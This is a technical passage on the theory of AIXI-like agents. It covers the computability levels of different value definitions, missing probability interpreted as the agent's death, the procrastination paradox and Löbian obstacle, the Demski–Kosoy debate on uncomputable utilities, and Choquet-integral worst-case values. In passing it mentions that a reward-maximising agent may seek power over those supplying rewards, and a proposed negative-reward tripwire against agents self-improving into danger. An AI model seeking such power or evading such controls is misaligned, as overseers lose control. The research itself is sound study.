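| Iterative AIXI | Discounted | Δ4, Π2-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| Iterative AIXI | Fixed lifetime | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| Recursive AIXI | Either | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| Iterative, known environment that may end | Discounted | Δ4, Σ3-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| Iterative, known environment that may end | Fixed lifetime | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
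| Recursive, known environment that may end | Either | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| Known environment that never ends | Either | Δ2 | Δ1 |

Iterative AIXI with a discounted, endless future is not limit computable, even if its policy only has to be nearly optimal. With the recursive value, a nearly optimal AIXI is limit computable despite its endless future. Leike and Hutter (2017) therefore made the recursive value their standard definition in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. They also dropped the distinction between discounted and fixed-lifetime agents, since both have the same computability levels under the recursive value.

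The abstracts of both papers state without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable. However, the bounds don't settle whether exactly optimal recursive AIXI is limit computable. It is no harder than Δ3, but the proven lower bound rules out only an algorithm that stops with the right answer. The lower bounds for AIXI in the table also rely on specially constructed universal machines, and Leike and Hutter don't know whether the bounds hold for all universal machines.

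They did prove that AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine. Suppose an algorithm could compute AIXI's policy. A short program could then run this algorithm and give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent follows the policy, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. AIXI would learn to expect almost nothing from following its policy. But the history never contradicts the program, so the program's weight never falls below its prior weight. If that prior weight is 2^-100, AIXI always expects at least 2^-100 from deviating. Once it expects less than that from following the policy, deviating is better, which is a contradiction because AIXI's policy is optimal by definition.

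The risky-path example shows why the recursive value is easier to approximate. When rewards can't be negative, counting more cycles never lowers the recursive value, so an algorithm can approach the true total from below, as Hutter's candidate programs for AIXItl do. The algorithm then has to divide by the probability of the current history, which makes the result limit computable. Counting more cycles can lower the iterative value as well as raise it, so no finite number of cycles gives a lower bound.

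### Exact ties between actions

In most rows of the table, finding the optimal policy is one level harder than coming within ε of it. The extra difficulty comes from exact ties, like the one between the two levers, because estimates at a finite stage can't confirm that two values are equal.

A simplified version of Leike and Hutter's proof uses a program q that may or may not keep printing symbols. The agent faces one of infinitely many environments, where environment i has probability 2^-i, and chooses once between left and right. Right gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Left gives the same rewards, but environment i first runs q until q prints its ith symbol. If q never prints that symbol, the agent receives no further percepts.

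If we scale the values so that right is worth 1, left is also worth 1 if q prints forever, but only 1 − 2^-n if q stops after n symbols. An agent that breaks ties by going left therefore goes left exactly when q prints forever, so anyone who could compute its choice could answer a Π2 question.

But an agent that accepts a loss of up to 0.01 only needs to know whether q ever prints a seventh symbol, because 2^-7 is less than 0.01. This is still a question about whether something ever happens, but an algorithm can settle on the answer by starting with "no", running q, and switching to "yes" if the seventh symbol appears.

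For the iterative value, a tolerance doesn't help. Let right now give a reward of 1/2 in every cycle, and let left give a reward of 1 each time q prints another symbol. With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the values are:

| | Left, recursive | Left, iterative | Right, either definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| q stops after 2 symbols | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| q stops after 10 symbols | 0.999 | 0 | 0.5 |
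| q prints forever | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The recursive agent goes left as soon as it knows that q prints two symbols. The iterative agent has to know whether q prints forever, and it loses 1/2 if it guesses wrong.

Leike and Hutter carried such an example over to AIXI by building a universal prior that gives the example's environment a weight of 1/2 and an ordinary universal prior a weight of 1/8. The example's environment gives the correct action an advantage of at least 1/4, and all other environments together can reduce that advantage by at most 1/8. The remaining advantage is at least 1/8, so the iterative agent must answer the Π2 question correctly even if it is allowed to lose up to 1/9.

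A fixed lifetime makes the iterative value easier to compute because the agent only needs to know whether q prints enough symbols to fill that lifetime. This lowers both of the value's levels by one. The upper bound for the optimal policy would also fall if some universal machine produced only finitely many ties for iterative AIXI, because a designer could store the right choice for each one. Leike and Hutter left open whether such a machine exists.

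### Missing probability as a chance of death

Leike and Hutter declined to debate whether it is reasonable to suppose that the environment might end. Martin, Everitt and Hutter argued in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that it is reasonable, and that we can interpret AIXI's semimeasure loss as its estimate of the probability that it will die.

By their definition, an agent dies in a cycle if the environment returns no percept. The agent then can't act again, because its policy only gives actions for histories that end with a percept. The probability of death after a history and an action is 1 minus the total probability of all possible next percepts. If the toy machine that printed 010 were an environment, an agent that had seen 010 would have a one-third chance of dying next, because program C has one third of the remaining weight.

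Another way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues proved that the two models are equivalent if the reward in this state is 0. Given any environment that may end, they construct one that never does:

1. Add a new percept, the death percept, with a reward of 0.
2. After each history, give the death percept exactly the probability that was missing.
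3. Once the death percept has appeared, repeat it with certainty in every later cycle.

The other percepts keep their probabilities, so their rewards contribute as much to the recursive value as before. The new percepts contribute their probability times 0, so every policy has the same value in both environments. This result depends on the recursive definition, because the iterative one would also discard the rewards received before death.

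An agent that uses the recursive value thus treats death as worth 0 in every future cycle, although its designer never chose this number. The agent needs no explicit concept of death to do this.

### Adding a constant to all rewards

In an environment that never ends, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because it raises the value of every policy by the same amount. If the environment can end, an agent that lives longer collects the added number more times.

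Suppose the weights are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the agent stays, it gets a reward of 0.6 in every cycle forever. If it leaves, it gets one reward of 0.9 and then the environment ends. Adding c to all rewards makes staying worth 0.6 + c and leaving worth (0.9 + c)/2:

| Added constant c | Stay | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.95 | Stay |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Stay |
| −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Tie |
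| −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Leave |
| −1 | −0.40 | −0.05 | Leave |

At c = −0.5 the agent already prefers to leave, even though both rewards are positive. Its choice depends on how the rewards of a longer life compare with one larger reward followed by zeros.

Martin and colleagues give death a value of 0, so shifting the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. They proved two theorems about how this affects an agent that knows its environment. If rewards can't be negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

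The designer can avoid this by adding the death state explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others. The worst-case rule for unfinished histories has the same effect automatically. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, the worst continuation after leaving is a reward of 0 forever, so leaving is worth 0.45, as before. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the worst continuation a reward of −1 forever. Leaving is then worth −0.05 − 0.5 = −0.55, while staying is worth −0.40. Staying is better by 0.15 in both cases.

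When the highest possible reward is 0, the recursive value assumes the best possible continuation instead of the worst. Leike and Hutter's theorems about the recursive value assume rewards between 0 and 1, where the two rules give the same result.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself until it became dangerous. Unlike other tripwires, this one wouldn't require the designer to specify a forbidden action or enforce a rule. They concede that such an agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a considerable challenge. The proposal also assumes that the missing probability corresponds to the agent's real chance of dying, which Wyeth and Hutter doubt.

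### What the agent believes about its own death

AIXI has to estimate from experience how dangerous its environment is, but it only ever experiences survival. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe counterpart that returns the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends. Each time the agent survives a cycle that might have killed it, it assigns more probability to the safe environment relative to the risky one. Only the agent's death would be evidence against the safe environment, and the agent can't learn from that evidence because it is dead.

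For example, suppose the true environment has a 10% chance of ending in each cycle, and the agent initially gives it the same weight as its safe counterpart:

| Cycles survived | Chance of surviving this long | Agent's belief in the risky environment | Its estimate of dying next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

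After 50 cycles, the agent underestimates the danger by a factor of about 200. The more danger it has survived, the safer it feels.

Martin and colleagues also proved that AIXI's estimated probability of dying at the next step approaches zero along the actions it takes in any computable environment, safe or risky. This limit applies only to histories that go on forever, which have probability zero in the example. The steady shift in belief towards the safe environment doesn't depend on the limit and occurs in every history that contains real danger.

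AIXI may remain cautious about actions it has never tried. Suppose one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff. With non-negative rewards, an agent that believes the cliff is deadly never jumps. It becomes certain that it will go on living, but its history is equally likely whether or not jumping kills, so its belief about the cliff doesn't change.

### What limit computability does not provide

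A limit-computable agent can act at any time on its current estimates, but it can't determine how accurate they are. Leike and Hutter point out that the answer is close to correct only if the program has run long enough, "which we do not know".

In a known environment that never ends, discounting solves this problem. With γ = 0.9, less than 1% of the total weight lies beyond the next 44 cycles. If the environment's probabilities are computable, an algorithm can calculate the value of those 44 cycles and stop, with a known bound on the remaining error. AIXI can ignore the distant future in the same way, but discounting doesn't help with programs that haven't yet returned even the next percept.

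Suppose that going left is worth 0.5 in every environment program that fits the history. Going right is worth 1 in programs with 40% of the weight, and the rest have printed nothing for that action after a billion steps. The agent estimates the value of going right at 0.4, so it goes left. This is correct if the remaining programs never print anything. If they all later print a reward of 1 and continue that way, going right was worth 1 and the agent has lost half the available value. The agent's estimates after a billion steps are the same in both cases.

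Small errors can also cause endless delay, even with discounting. Suppose a door leads to a room where the agent gets a reward of 1 in every cycle, while waiting outside gives 0. With γ = 0.9, and with values scaled so that entering now is worth 1, entering one cycle later is worth 0.9. An agent that accepts any action within 0.15 of the best may wait, since waiting one cycle loses only 0.1. It faces the same comparison in every later cycle, so it may stay outside forever and get no reward.

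Leike and Hutter's definition of an ε-optimal policy rules this out, because it requires the value of the entire policy to be within ε of the best after every history. The construction in their proof applies ε to each action separately, which isn't quite enough, but a smaller tolerance δ fixes this. With γ = 0.9, an agent that loses at most δ in each cycle loses at most 10δ in total, so any δ below ε/10 is small enough. They also note that the tolerance may shrink over time at any computable rate.

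No such repair works for the undiscounted button problem, because the theorems assume that the weights of all future rewards have a finite sum, as they do with discounting or a fixed lifetime. Without either, Mennen's agent delays forever even if it makes no calculation errors.

The agent can still use Mennen's remedy of committing once to a nearly optimal policy. But it can't reliably find such a policy by choosing a nearly optimal action in each cycle, however small its tolerance. With discounting, the losses from the individual decisions add up to the loss of the whole policy. Here they don't, because each decision to wait leaves the supremum at 1 and so loses nothing, even though an agent that waits forever loses all of that value.

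## 2013 to 2021: self-trusting agents and the dispute over goals that allow endless delay

An agent can also delay forever because it trusts its own later reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posed this problem in 2013 as the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, developed it for agents that act on mathematical proofs.

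In their simple version of the button problem, pressing the button is worth 1 no matter when the agent does it, and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing in cycle 1 is therefore an optimal policy, and the agent fails only because it reasons badly.

### The argument line by line

AIXI assumes that its later selves will choose the best actions. Fallenstein and Soares's agent treats its later selves as part of its environment and has to work out what they will do. It has a default action and an untrusted program, the suggester, which may propose a different one. The agent takes the proposed action only if it can verify the suggester's proof, in a fixed formal system T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default.

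In the button problem, the default is to press. The suggester proposes waiting and argues as follows:

1. Suppose the agent waits. In the next cycle, the same program faces the same choice.
2. That program will either press or wait.
3. If it presses, the goal is achieved.
4. If it waits, it must have a proof in T that waiting still leads to a press, because its code doesn't let it wait otherwise.
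5. Whatever T proves is true, so a press will follow in this case too.
6. A press follows either way, so waiting now is worth as much as pressing now.

This is the proof the agent requires, so it waits. The same proof is valid in every later cycle, and the agent never presses.

All the steps except the fifth follow from the program's code. Step 5 requires self-trust, which means that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. If φ is "0 = 1", T proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows more generally that whenever T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", it also proves φ. An agent with such a system could prove that any action, however bad, is at least as good as its default.

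Yudkowsky's version gives the agent a different formal system in each cycle, and each system proves that the next one is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. These systems can't be sound, because they prove that the agent will eventually press the button even if it never does. They can still be consistent, because the agent could always press the button in the next cycle, so no finite record can refute the claim.

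Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't necessarily help. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic logic proposed by Paul Christiano and others in 2013 suffers from almost the same paradox.

### How much an agent can trust itself

Suppose the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume. Then ZFC can't prove its own soundness, so step 5 fails, the suggester has no proof, and the agent presses. But for the same reason, the agent can't approve even an obviously safe rewrite of its own code if the new version also relies on ZFC. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution must not bring back the paradox.

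One partial solution is for the agent to use a weaker system after each rewrite. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the axiom that Tₙ is sound. An agent that starts with T₇ can justify waiting seven times. In the eighth cycle it has only ZFC left, so it presses the button. The index limits delay as a fixed lifetime would, but it also limits the agent to seven rewrites of any kind.

Fallenstein avoided the countdown with an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every time n, such-and-such holds", where an algorithm can check each n. "The AI never destroys the world" is an example, because if it is false, a finite record will refute it. No finite record can refute "the agent will press eventually", so it doesn't have this form and step 5 can't be applied to it.

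With discounting, Fallenstein and Soares can put the comparison between two actions into the required form. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The suggested action is at least as good as the default exactly when, for all m and n,

(suggested action's discounted reward up to cycle m) + (total weight of the cycles after m) ≥ (default's discounted reward up to cycle n).

The left side is the best-case value of the suggested action after m cycles, and the right side is the worst-case value of the default after n. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the default earns a total of 0.6, and the suggested action earns nothing. After one cycle, the best-case value of the suggested action is 0.5. The worst-case value of the default exceeds 0.5 after a finite number of cycles, so a finite calculation can show that the suggested action is worse. In the undiscounted button problem, the best-case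 value of waiting stays at 1 forever, so no finite calculation can show that waiting is worse.

### Bad self-prediction and the missing best press time

For the simple button, an agent that predicts its later selves correctly can't delay forever. If none of them would press the button, the agent predicts this and presses it now, because 1 is better than 0.

Correct prediction doesn't solve the original button problem, in which first pressing the button in cycle t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. From cycle 2 on, each self should wait if any later self would press, since waiting earns a higher reward, and should press if none would. If the self in cycle 5 would press, then no later self would. But then the self in cycle 6 has no later press to wait for, so it should press, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out a press in every cycle from 2 on. But if none of these selves would press,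 each of them should, which is also a contradiction.

So the selves can't all predict one another correctly and all choose their best action, even if they randomise. If every self did both, the expected payoff at each cycle would be at least as high as the payoff from pressing at any later cycle. It would therefore have to be at least 1, but every press yields less than 1.

Better reasoning about oneself can therefore remove the procrastination paradox, but it can't find a best time to press the button when none exists. In the original problem, the designer has to change the goal or accept a suboptimal policy, as Mennen did.

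### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether the probability that a program outputs 1 is above or below a given threshold, even if the program consults the same oracle. It avoids contradictions because it may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. Reflective oracles therefore suit agents that have to predict themselves, but *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that such agents may still never press the simple button.

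Let a(i) be the probability that the agent presses in cycle i, and let b(i) be the probability, according to the oracle, of a press in cycle i or later. The agent must press in cycle i if b(i+1) is less than 1. If b(i+1) is exactly 1, pressing and waiting look equally good, and it may do either. The probabilities must also satisfy

b(i) = a(i) + (1 − a(i)) × b(i+1).

Suppose some b(i) were less than 1. By the formula, b(i+1) would also be less than 1, so the agent would press in cycle i. Then a(i) would equal 1, and so would b(i), which contradicts the assumption. So every b(i) is 1, meaning the oracle assigns probability 1 to the claim that the agent will eventually press.

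But every a(i) may be 0, because the formula then reduces to 1 = 0 + 1 × 1. Each agent waits because the oracle predicts a later press, and that prediction rests only on the same prediction one cycle later. The equations also allow every agent to press, so endless delay is possible but not inevitable. If there were a last cycle, the agent would press by then, because nobody could press afterward.

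Fallenstein suggested allowing only utilities that are continuous in the agent's actions and then proving that agents with reflective oracles act optimally. The post doesn't prove such a theorem, but an example with discounting shows why the approach might work. Suppose a press n cycles from now is worth 0.9^n and the agent waits in every cycle. The value of waiting in each cycle must then be 0.9 times its value in the next. If the oracle assigned waiting a value of 0.5 in cycle 1, it would have to assign about 0.56 in cycle 2 and 1.05 in cycle 8, which is more than any press is worth. The only consistent value for waiting forever is 0, so an agent that uses this value will press.

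In the discussion of the post, one participant wondered whether continuity is desirable, and whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts forever. Someone who says no has a utility function that isn't lower semicontinuous, like the one with a bonus for endless life. This doesn't count against upper semicontinuity, which is enough to rule out the oracle's unfounded prediction. The prediction can't exceed the best-case value, and upper semicontinuity makes the best-case value fall to the true value.

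Another participant found it hard to take the paradox seriously, because infinite situations seem so unlikely and so many methods of reasoning fail in them. The participant's best explanation of why it matters was that people see at once that the agent has to press now, so a theory that misses this hasn't captured how people reason about infinite situations. The reply pointed to the practical aim of building AI systems that trust the successors they create. An infinite chain of systems that each trust the next would achieve that aim, but the systems would also prove that one of them will press when none ever does.

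### Demski's case for uncomputable utilities

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) objected to the assumption that a rational agent's utility must be a computable function of complete worlds. His example is a button that gives 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. A late press isn't worth more than an early one, so this is the procrastination paradox's button on a different scale, and its utility isn't computable either.

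Some people would gladly exclude such goals, but Demski asked why we should assume that no human values have this structure. If a rational agent can have such a preference, a theory that rules it out in advance might misrepresent what people want.

His alternative follows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent assigns expected utilities directly to events, such as "no press in the first ten cycles", without deriving them from the utilities of complete histories. The main requirement is that an event's value equals the weighted average of the values of the cases it divides into.

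For example, suppose an agent gives a first press at cycle t a probability of 2^-(t+1), and gives never pressing the remaining 1/2. As it observes cycles without a press, its expectations change:

| Cycles without a press | Probability of a later press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

After n cycles the probability is 1/(1 + 2^n), which is easy to compute even though the utility of a complete history isn't. If the agent can choose, it presses at once for a utility of 10. Demski uses this only to illustrate consistent updating. The agent's beliefs about its own future are given, so the example doesn't address the logical difficulty behind the paradox.

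### Logical induction as a remedy

To address that difficulty, Demski turned to logical induction, a 2016 method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. An agent could use these prices to estimate the expected utility of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate.

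Demski thought such an agent would press the simple button, because any doubt about a later press makes pressing now better. But he conceded that the agent might wait forever if delay had a real benefit. Logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about uncomputable questions such as whether someone will ever stop procrastinating, so an agent may consistently expect to press one day and never do so.

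In a later exchange with Kosoy, Demski sketched an argument that the agent eventually presses the simple button. Logical induction approaches certainty about a statement only if its formal system proves the statement. Suppose the agent never presses and its system is sound. Then the system can't prove that a press will come, so the probability of one settles below 1, say at 0.999. The value of pressing immediately approaches 1, so it eventually exceeds the value of waiting and the agent should press, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

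The argument seems to extend to the original button problem. If the probability that the button is ever pressed settles at 0.999, waiting is worth at most about 0.999, while pressing after cycle 1,000 is worth more. Demski was less sure about cases where the agent has a real reason to delay. He suspected that the agent would wait forever only if it stayed confident that it would press later and always had something better to do in the meantime. He thought these conditions would be difficult to arrange.

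One gap is that the agent estimates the value of pressing today by assuming that it presses today. If it never presses, the probability of this assumption approaches zero, and small errors become important. Suppose the market assigns probability 0.001 to the agent pressing today, but only 0.0008 to "the agent presses today and the button is therefore pressed at some point." These should be equal, and they differ by only 0.0002, but the estimated chance of success from pressing today is 0.0008/0.001 = 80%, so the agent may prefer to wait. A proof would have to show that such errors shrink faster than the probability of pressing.

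### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy agreed with Demski that an agent shouldn't need to know fundamental physics to have a goal, but she disagreed about computability. In 2020 she called discontinuous utilities "strange and poorly motivated" and pointed out that they may have no optimal policy. Demski replied that one could try to bound the agent's losses instead. For goals like the button, he thought people would have to judge for themselves whether the agent had waited too long.

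This reply works better for the original button problem than for the simple one, where a best policy exists despite the discontinuity. In the simple problem, Kosoy's objection has to rest on the difficulty of predicting a press. In a December 2021 review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, she gave an example in which this difficulty remains even when a computable process produces the presses.

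Before the first round, coin flips choose a random program for a universal machine, as in Solomonoff's prior. A press occurs in round n if and only if the program halts after exactly n steps. Anyone can simulate this process by choosing a program this way and running it one step per round. We can also calculate the exact probability of a press in round n. A program can read at most n bits in n steps, so we only need to run finitely many programs and add up the weights of those that halt at step n.

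But the probability that a press ever occurs is the total weight of all programs that halt. This is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which no algorithm can compute. If we knew the first 20 binary digits of Ω, we could run all programs in turns until the weight of those that had halted reached the number given by those digits. Any program of up to 20 bits that halted later would add at least 2^-20 and push the total above Ω. So we would know which programs of up to 20 bits ever halt, and with more digits we could solve the halting problem.

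Observing more rounds doesn't make the calculation any easier. Let Ωₙ be the weight of the programs that halt within n steps, which we can compute. After n rounds without a press, the probability of a later press is

(Ω − Ωₙ) / (1 − Ωₙ).

An algorithm that computed this probability for any n would also let us compute Ω. With Demski's payoffs, the expected utility at the start is 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too. An agent that could correctly compare this gamble with any guaranteed payoff could therefore compute Ω.

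Worst-case values give a partial answer. If we stop after n steps and count every unfinished history as one without a press, the expected utility is 20Ωₙ − 10. Like the estimates of M, this approaches the true value from below, and we have no way to tell how far away it is. The best-case value is 10 for every n.

The example weakens Demski's case because it shows that replacing a utility function with expectations for events doesn't always make the calculation possible, but it doesn't prove that uncomputable goals are irrational. Demski argued that human values might be only limit computable, as the endpoint of philosophical deliberation that never finishes. Logical induction can still provide estimates for such goals, but the estimates need not converge to the correct values. A sound formal system can determine only finitely many digits of Ω, and logical induction never becomes certain of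 the others.

Kosoy also gave little weight to arguments from the supposed nature of human values. She was more confident in a general theory of rationality than in detailed claims about what people value. If the theory required continuous utilities, she would first try to describe human values using them. She also noted that researchers did not yet fully understand agents with computable utilities, so it was early to generalise.

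### What each side would have to prove

Demski needs a theorem that an agent using logical induction eventually presses the button, or loses only a bounded amount, in a well-defined class of problems with discontinuous utilities. Kosoy said she would be interested in a rigorous result of this kind. But to change her mind about the general theory, he would need a framework that allows a wider class of goals and keeps all the guarantees of infra-Bayesianism, her theory of decisions under Knightian uncertainty. Demski agreed that logical induction doesn't achieve this by itself, but suspected that a broader theory could combine the two.

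No such theorem appears to have been published since. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski later studied the conditions under which an agent's earlier selves trust its later ones, in a model where some actions modify the agent. The paper describes its results as "mathematical sketches".

Existing theorems show that best policies exist for continuous, bounded utilities. Kosoy would still have to show that restricting agents to these goals excludes nothing important. She can't do so by arguing that continuous utilities closely approximate all the others, because none closely approximates the simple button's utility. Suppose a continuous utility differs from the button's by at most d at every history. It then gives every press at least 1 − d and never pressing at most d. Later and later presses converge to never pressing, so by continuity never pressing must also be worth at least 1 − d. Therefore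 d is at least 1/2.

Such a large error may have no effect if the agent can press in cycle 1. Suppose instead that the button is locked until cycle 10,000, and the agent has to give up 0.01 of utility now to keep it working until then. By the original goal, this is clearly worthwhile. But if a press at cycle t is worth 0.999^t, a press at cycle 10,000 is worth about 0.00005, so the agent lets the button break.

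## 2025: worst-case values as Choquet integrals

Infra-Bayesianism, the theory whose guarantees Kosoy wants to keep, judges an option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability measures. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter reached a similar rule while trying to make AIXI pursue goals other than reward, partly because an agent that maximises reward may seek power over the people who supply the reward. A utility function for infinite histories doesn't determine what a history is worth if a program stops partway through, so they had to decide how to interpret the probability that goes missing when this happens. They proposed treating it as ignorance about what comes next. Under the decision rule they studied, this gives each unfinished history its worst-case value, as in the proposal made about ten years earlier.

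### From missing probability to a set of measures

A semimeasure such as the universal prior gives probabilities only to beginnings of histories. Calculating an expected utility may also require the probabilities of more complicated events, such as "the agent presses the button at some point". Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure that gives the empty history probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure P over finite and infinite histories. Under P, the history ends at x with probability L(x), the semimeasure loss at x. For the toy machine, P gives 1/2 to 000000…, 1/4 to 010101…, 1/8 to 111111… and 1/8 to the finite string 010.

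They then define the probability ν(S) of any set S of infinite histories as P(S) plus the sum of P(x) over every finite history x whose infinite continuations all belong to S. Program C's 1/8 therefore counts towards "the string begins with 01", because every continuation of 010 begins that way, but not towards "the fourth symbol is 0" or "the fourth symbol is 1". Those last two events have probabilities 1/2 and 3/8, which add up to only 7/8, although every infinite string belongs to one of them.

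Many ordinary probability measures on infinite histories give every event at least the probability that ν gives it. These measures form the core of ν. Each of them spreads the 1/8 at 010 over the continuations of 010, so after the data 010, the probability that the next symbol is 1 can be anything from 2/3 to 1. If the missing probability represents ignorance, the prior gives no reason to prefer one member of the core to another.

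### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, extends the idea of an expected value to probabilities that don't add up. For a utility f that is never negative, it is

∮ f dν = the integral of ν(f ≥ b) over all b from 0 to infinity.

To compute the Choquet integral of a utility f, we integrate ν(f ≥ b), the probability that f is at least b, over all levels b ≥ 0. If f can be negative, we also add the integral of ν(f ≥ b) − 1 over all b < 0. When ν is an ordinary probability measure, the result is the expected value of f.

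Suppose the next percept leads to one of two branches. The left branch has probability 0.5 and a utility of 0.2, and the right branch has probability 0.3 and a utility of 1. The remaining 0.2 belongs to programs that print nothing more. Every infinite history has a utility of at least 0.2, so ν(f ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 0.2. Between 0.2 and 1, only the right branch is good enough, so ν(f ≥ b) is 0.3. The Choquet integral is

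0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

Now compare this with the compatible measures. Each one gives some part s of the missing 0.2 to the left branch and the rest to the right, for an expected utility of

0.2 × (0.5 + s) + 1 × (0.5 − s) = 0.6 − 0.8s.

This is lowest when s = 0.2, where it is also 0.44. The Choquet integral thus equals the expected utility under the worst compatible measure, which here assigns all the missing probability to the left branch.

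This equality depends on a property called convexity, which the lecture notes *Choquet Integral* define by the inequality

ν(E) + ν(F) ≤ ν(E or F) + ν(E and F)

for any two events E and F. Semimeasures built from P always have this property. Without it, the formula can return a number that isn't the minimum of anything. If ν gave the left branch 0.7 and the right branch 0.6, the Choquet integral would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, but no probability measure is compatible with those numbers, because they add up to more than 1.

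### The same value from unfinished histories

Wyeth and Hutter also prove a lemma that connects this integral to the worst-case rule. They extend f to finite histories by setting f(x) to the infimum of f over all infinite continuations of x. The Choquet integral of f under ν then equals the ordinary expected value of the extended f under P.

A finite history x contributes to ν(f ≥ b) exactly when all its infinite continuations have utility at least b, which means the infimum of their utilities is at least b. So for every b, ν(f ≥ b) equals the probability under P that the extended utility is at least b. Integrating over b proves that the Choquet integral equals the expected extended utility under P.

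In the two-branch example, the unfinished history could continue into either branch, so its worst-case value is 0.2. The expected value under P is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is again 0.44.

In decision theory, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1994) had already shown in *Additive representations of non-additive measures and the Choquet integral* that, for finitely many outcomes, such an integral is an average of minima. For AIXI, the lemma means that an agent that seems to distrust its probabilities still maximises an ordinary expected utility, if we also assign utilities to finite histories.

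The lemma also shows when the recursive value, which credits rewards received before the environment ends, is a Choquet integral. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two are equal if the possible rewards form a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0, because the worst continuation then adds no reward.

The designer has more freedom under the death reading, because an ending can have any utility. If the designer assigns 0.7 to an ending but some continuation of the same history is worth only 0.2, then 0.7 isn't a worst-case value, and the resulting expected utility is not in general a Choquet integral.

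### The perilous environment

In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous environment" example, the agent chooses action 1 or 2 in each cycle and receives a reward equal to that number. But whenever it chooses 2, the environment ends with probability 1/2 before returning the reward. The reward at cycle t has weight 2^-t.

The safe policy always chooses 1, never ends and has a value of 1. The risky policy always chooses 2 and receives its tth reward with probability 2^-t. Its recursive value is the sum of 2 × 2^-t × 2^-t over all t, which is 2/3, so the recursive agent chooses the safe policy.

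The possible rewards here are 1 and 2, so they don't include 0 and the theorem doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the risky policy's Choquet value is higher than 2/3, without calculating it. After n rewards of 2, the agent has a discounted total of 2 − 2 × 2^-n. The worst continuation adds a reward of 1 in every later cycle, which is worth 2^-n, so the worst-case value is 2 − 2^-n:

| Rewards received before the end | Probability | Total so far | Worst-case value |
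|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Average over all n | | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The average of the last column is the sum of 2^-(n+1) × (2 − 2^-n) over n = 0, 1, 2, ..., which is 2 − 2/3 = 4/3. This is more than the safe policy's value of 1, so the Choquet agent takes the risk.

Oddly, the pessimistic rule favours the risky policy. When the environment ends, this agent assumes that the interaction continues with the lowest possible rewards, which here means 1, rather than counting all later rewards as lost. Even if the program stops before the first reward, the history is worth 1, as much as playing safe forever.

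The result therefore depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the lowest listed reward is m, the risky policy has value (2 + 2m)/3, so the agent takes the risk only if m is above 1/2. The infimum is taken over every conceivable continuation, whether or not any environment would produce it. Adding a reward of 0 that the environment never gives would therefore lower the risky policy's value from 4/3 to 2/3 and reverse the choice.

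### Adding a constant

A constant added to all rewards can change the choices of a recursive agent, but not those of a Choquet agent. Adding c to the utility of every infinite history also adds c to every infimum, and the probabilities under P add up to 1, so every policy's value rises by exactly c. In the perilous environment, the weights of all the cycles add up to 1, so adding c to each reward does the same:

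| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Recursive: safe | Recursive: risky | Choquet: safe | Choquet: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
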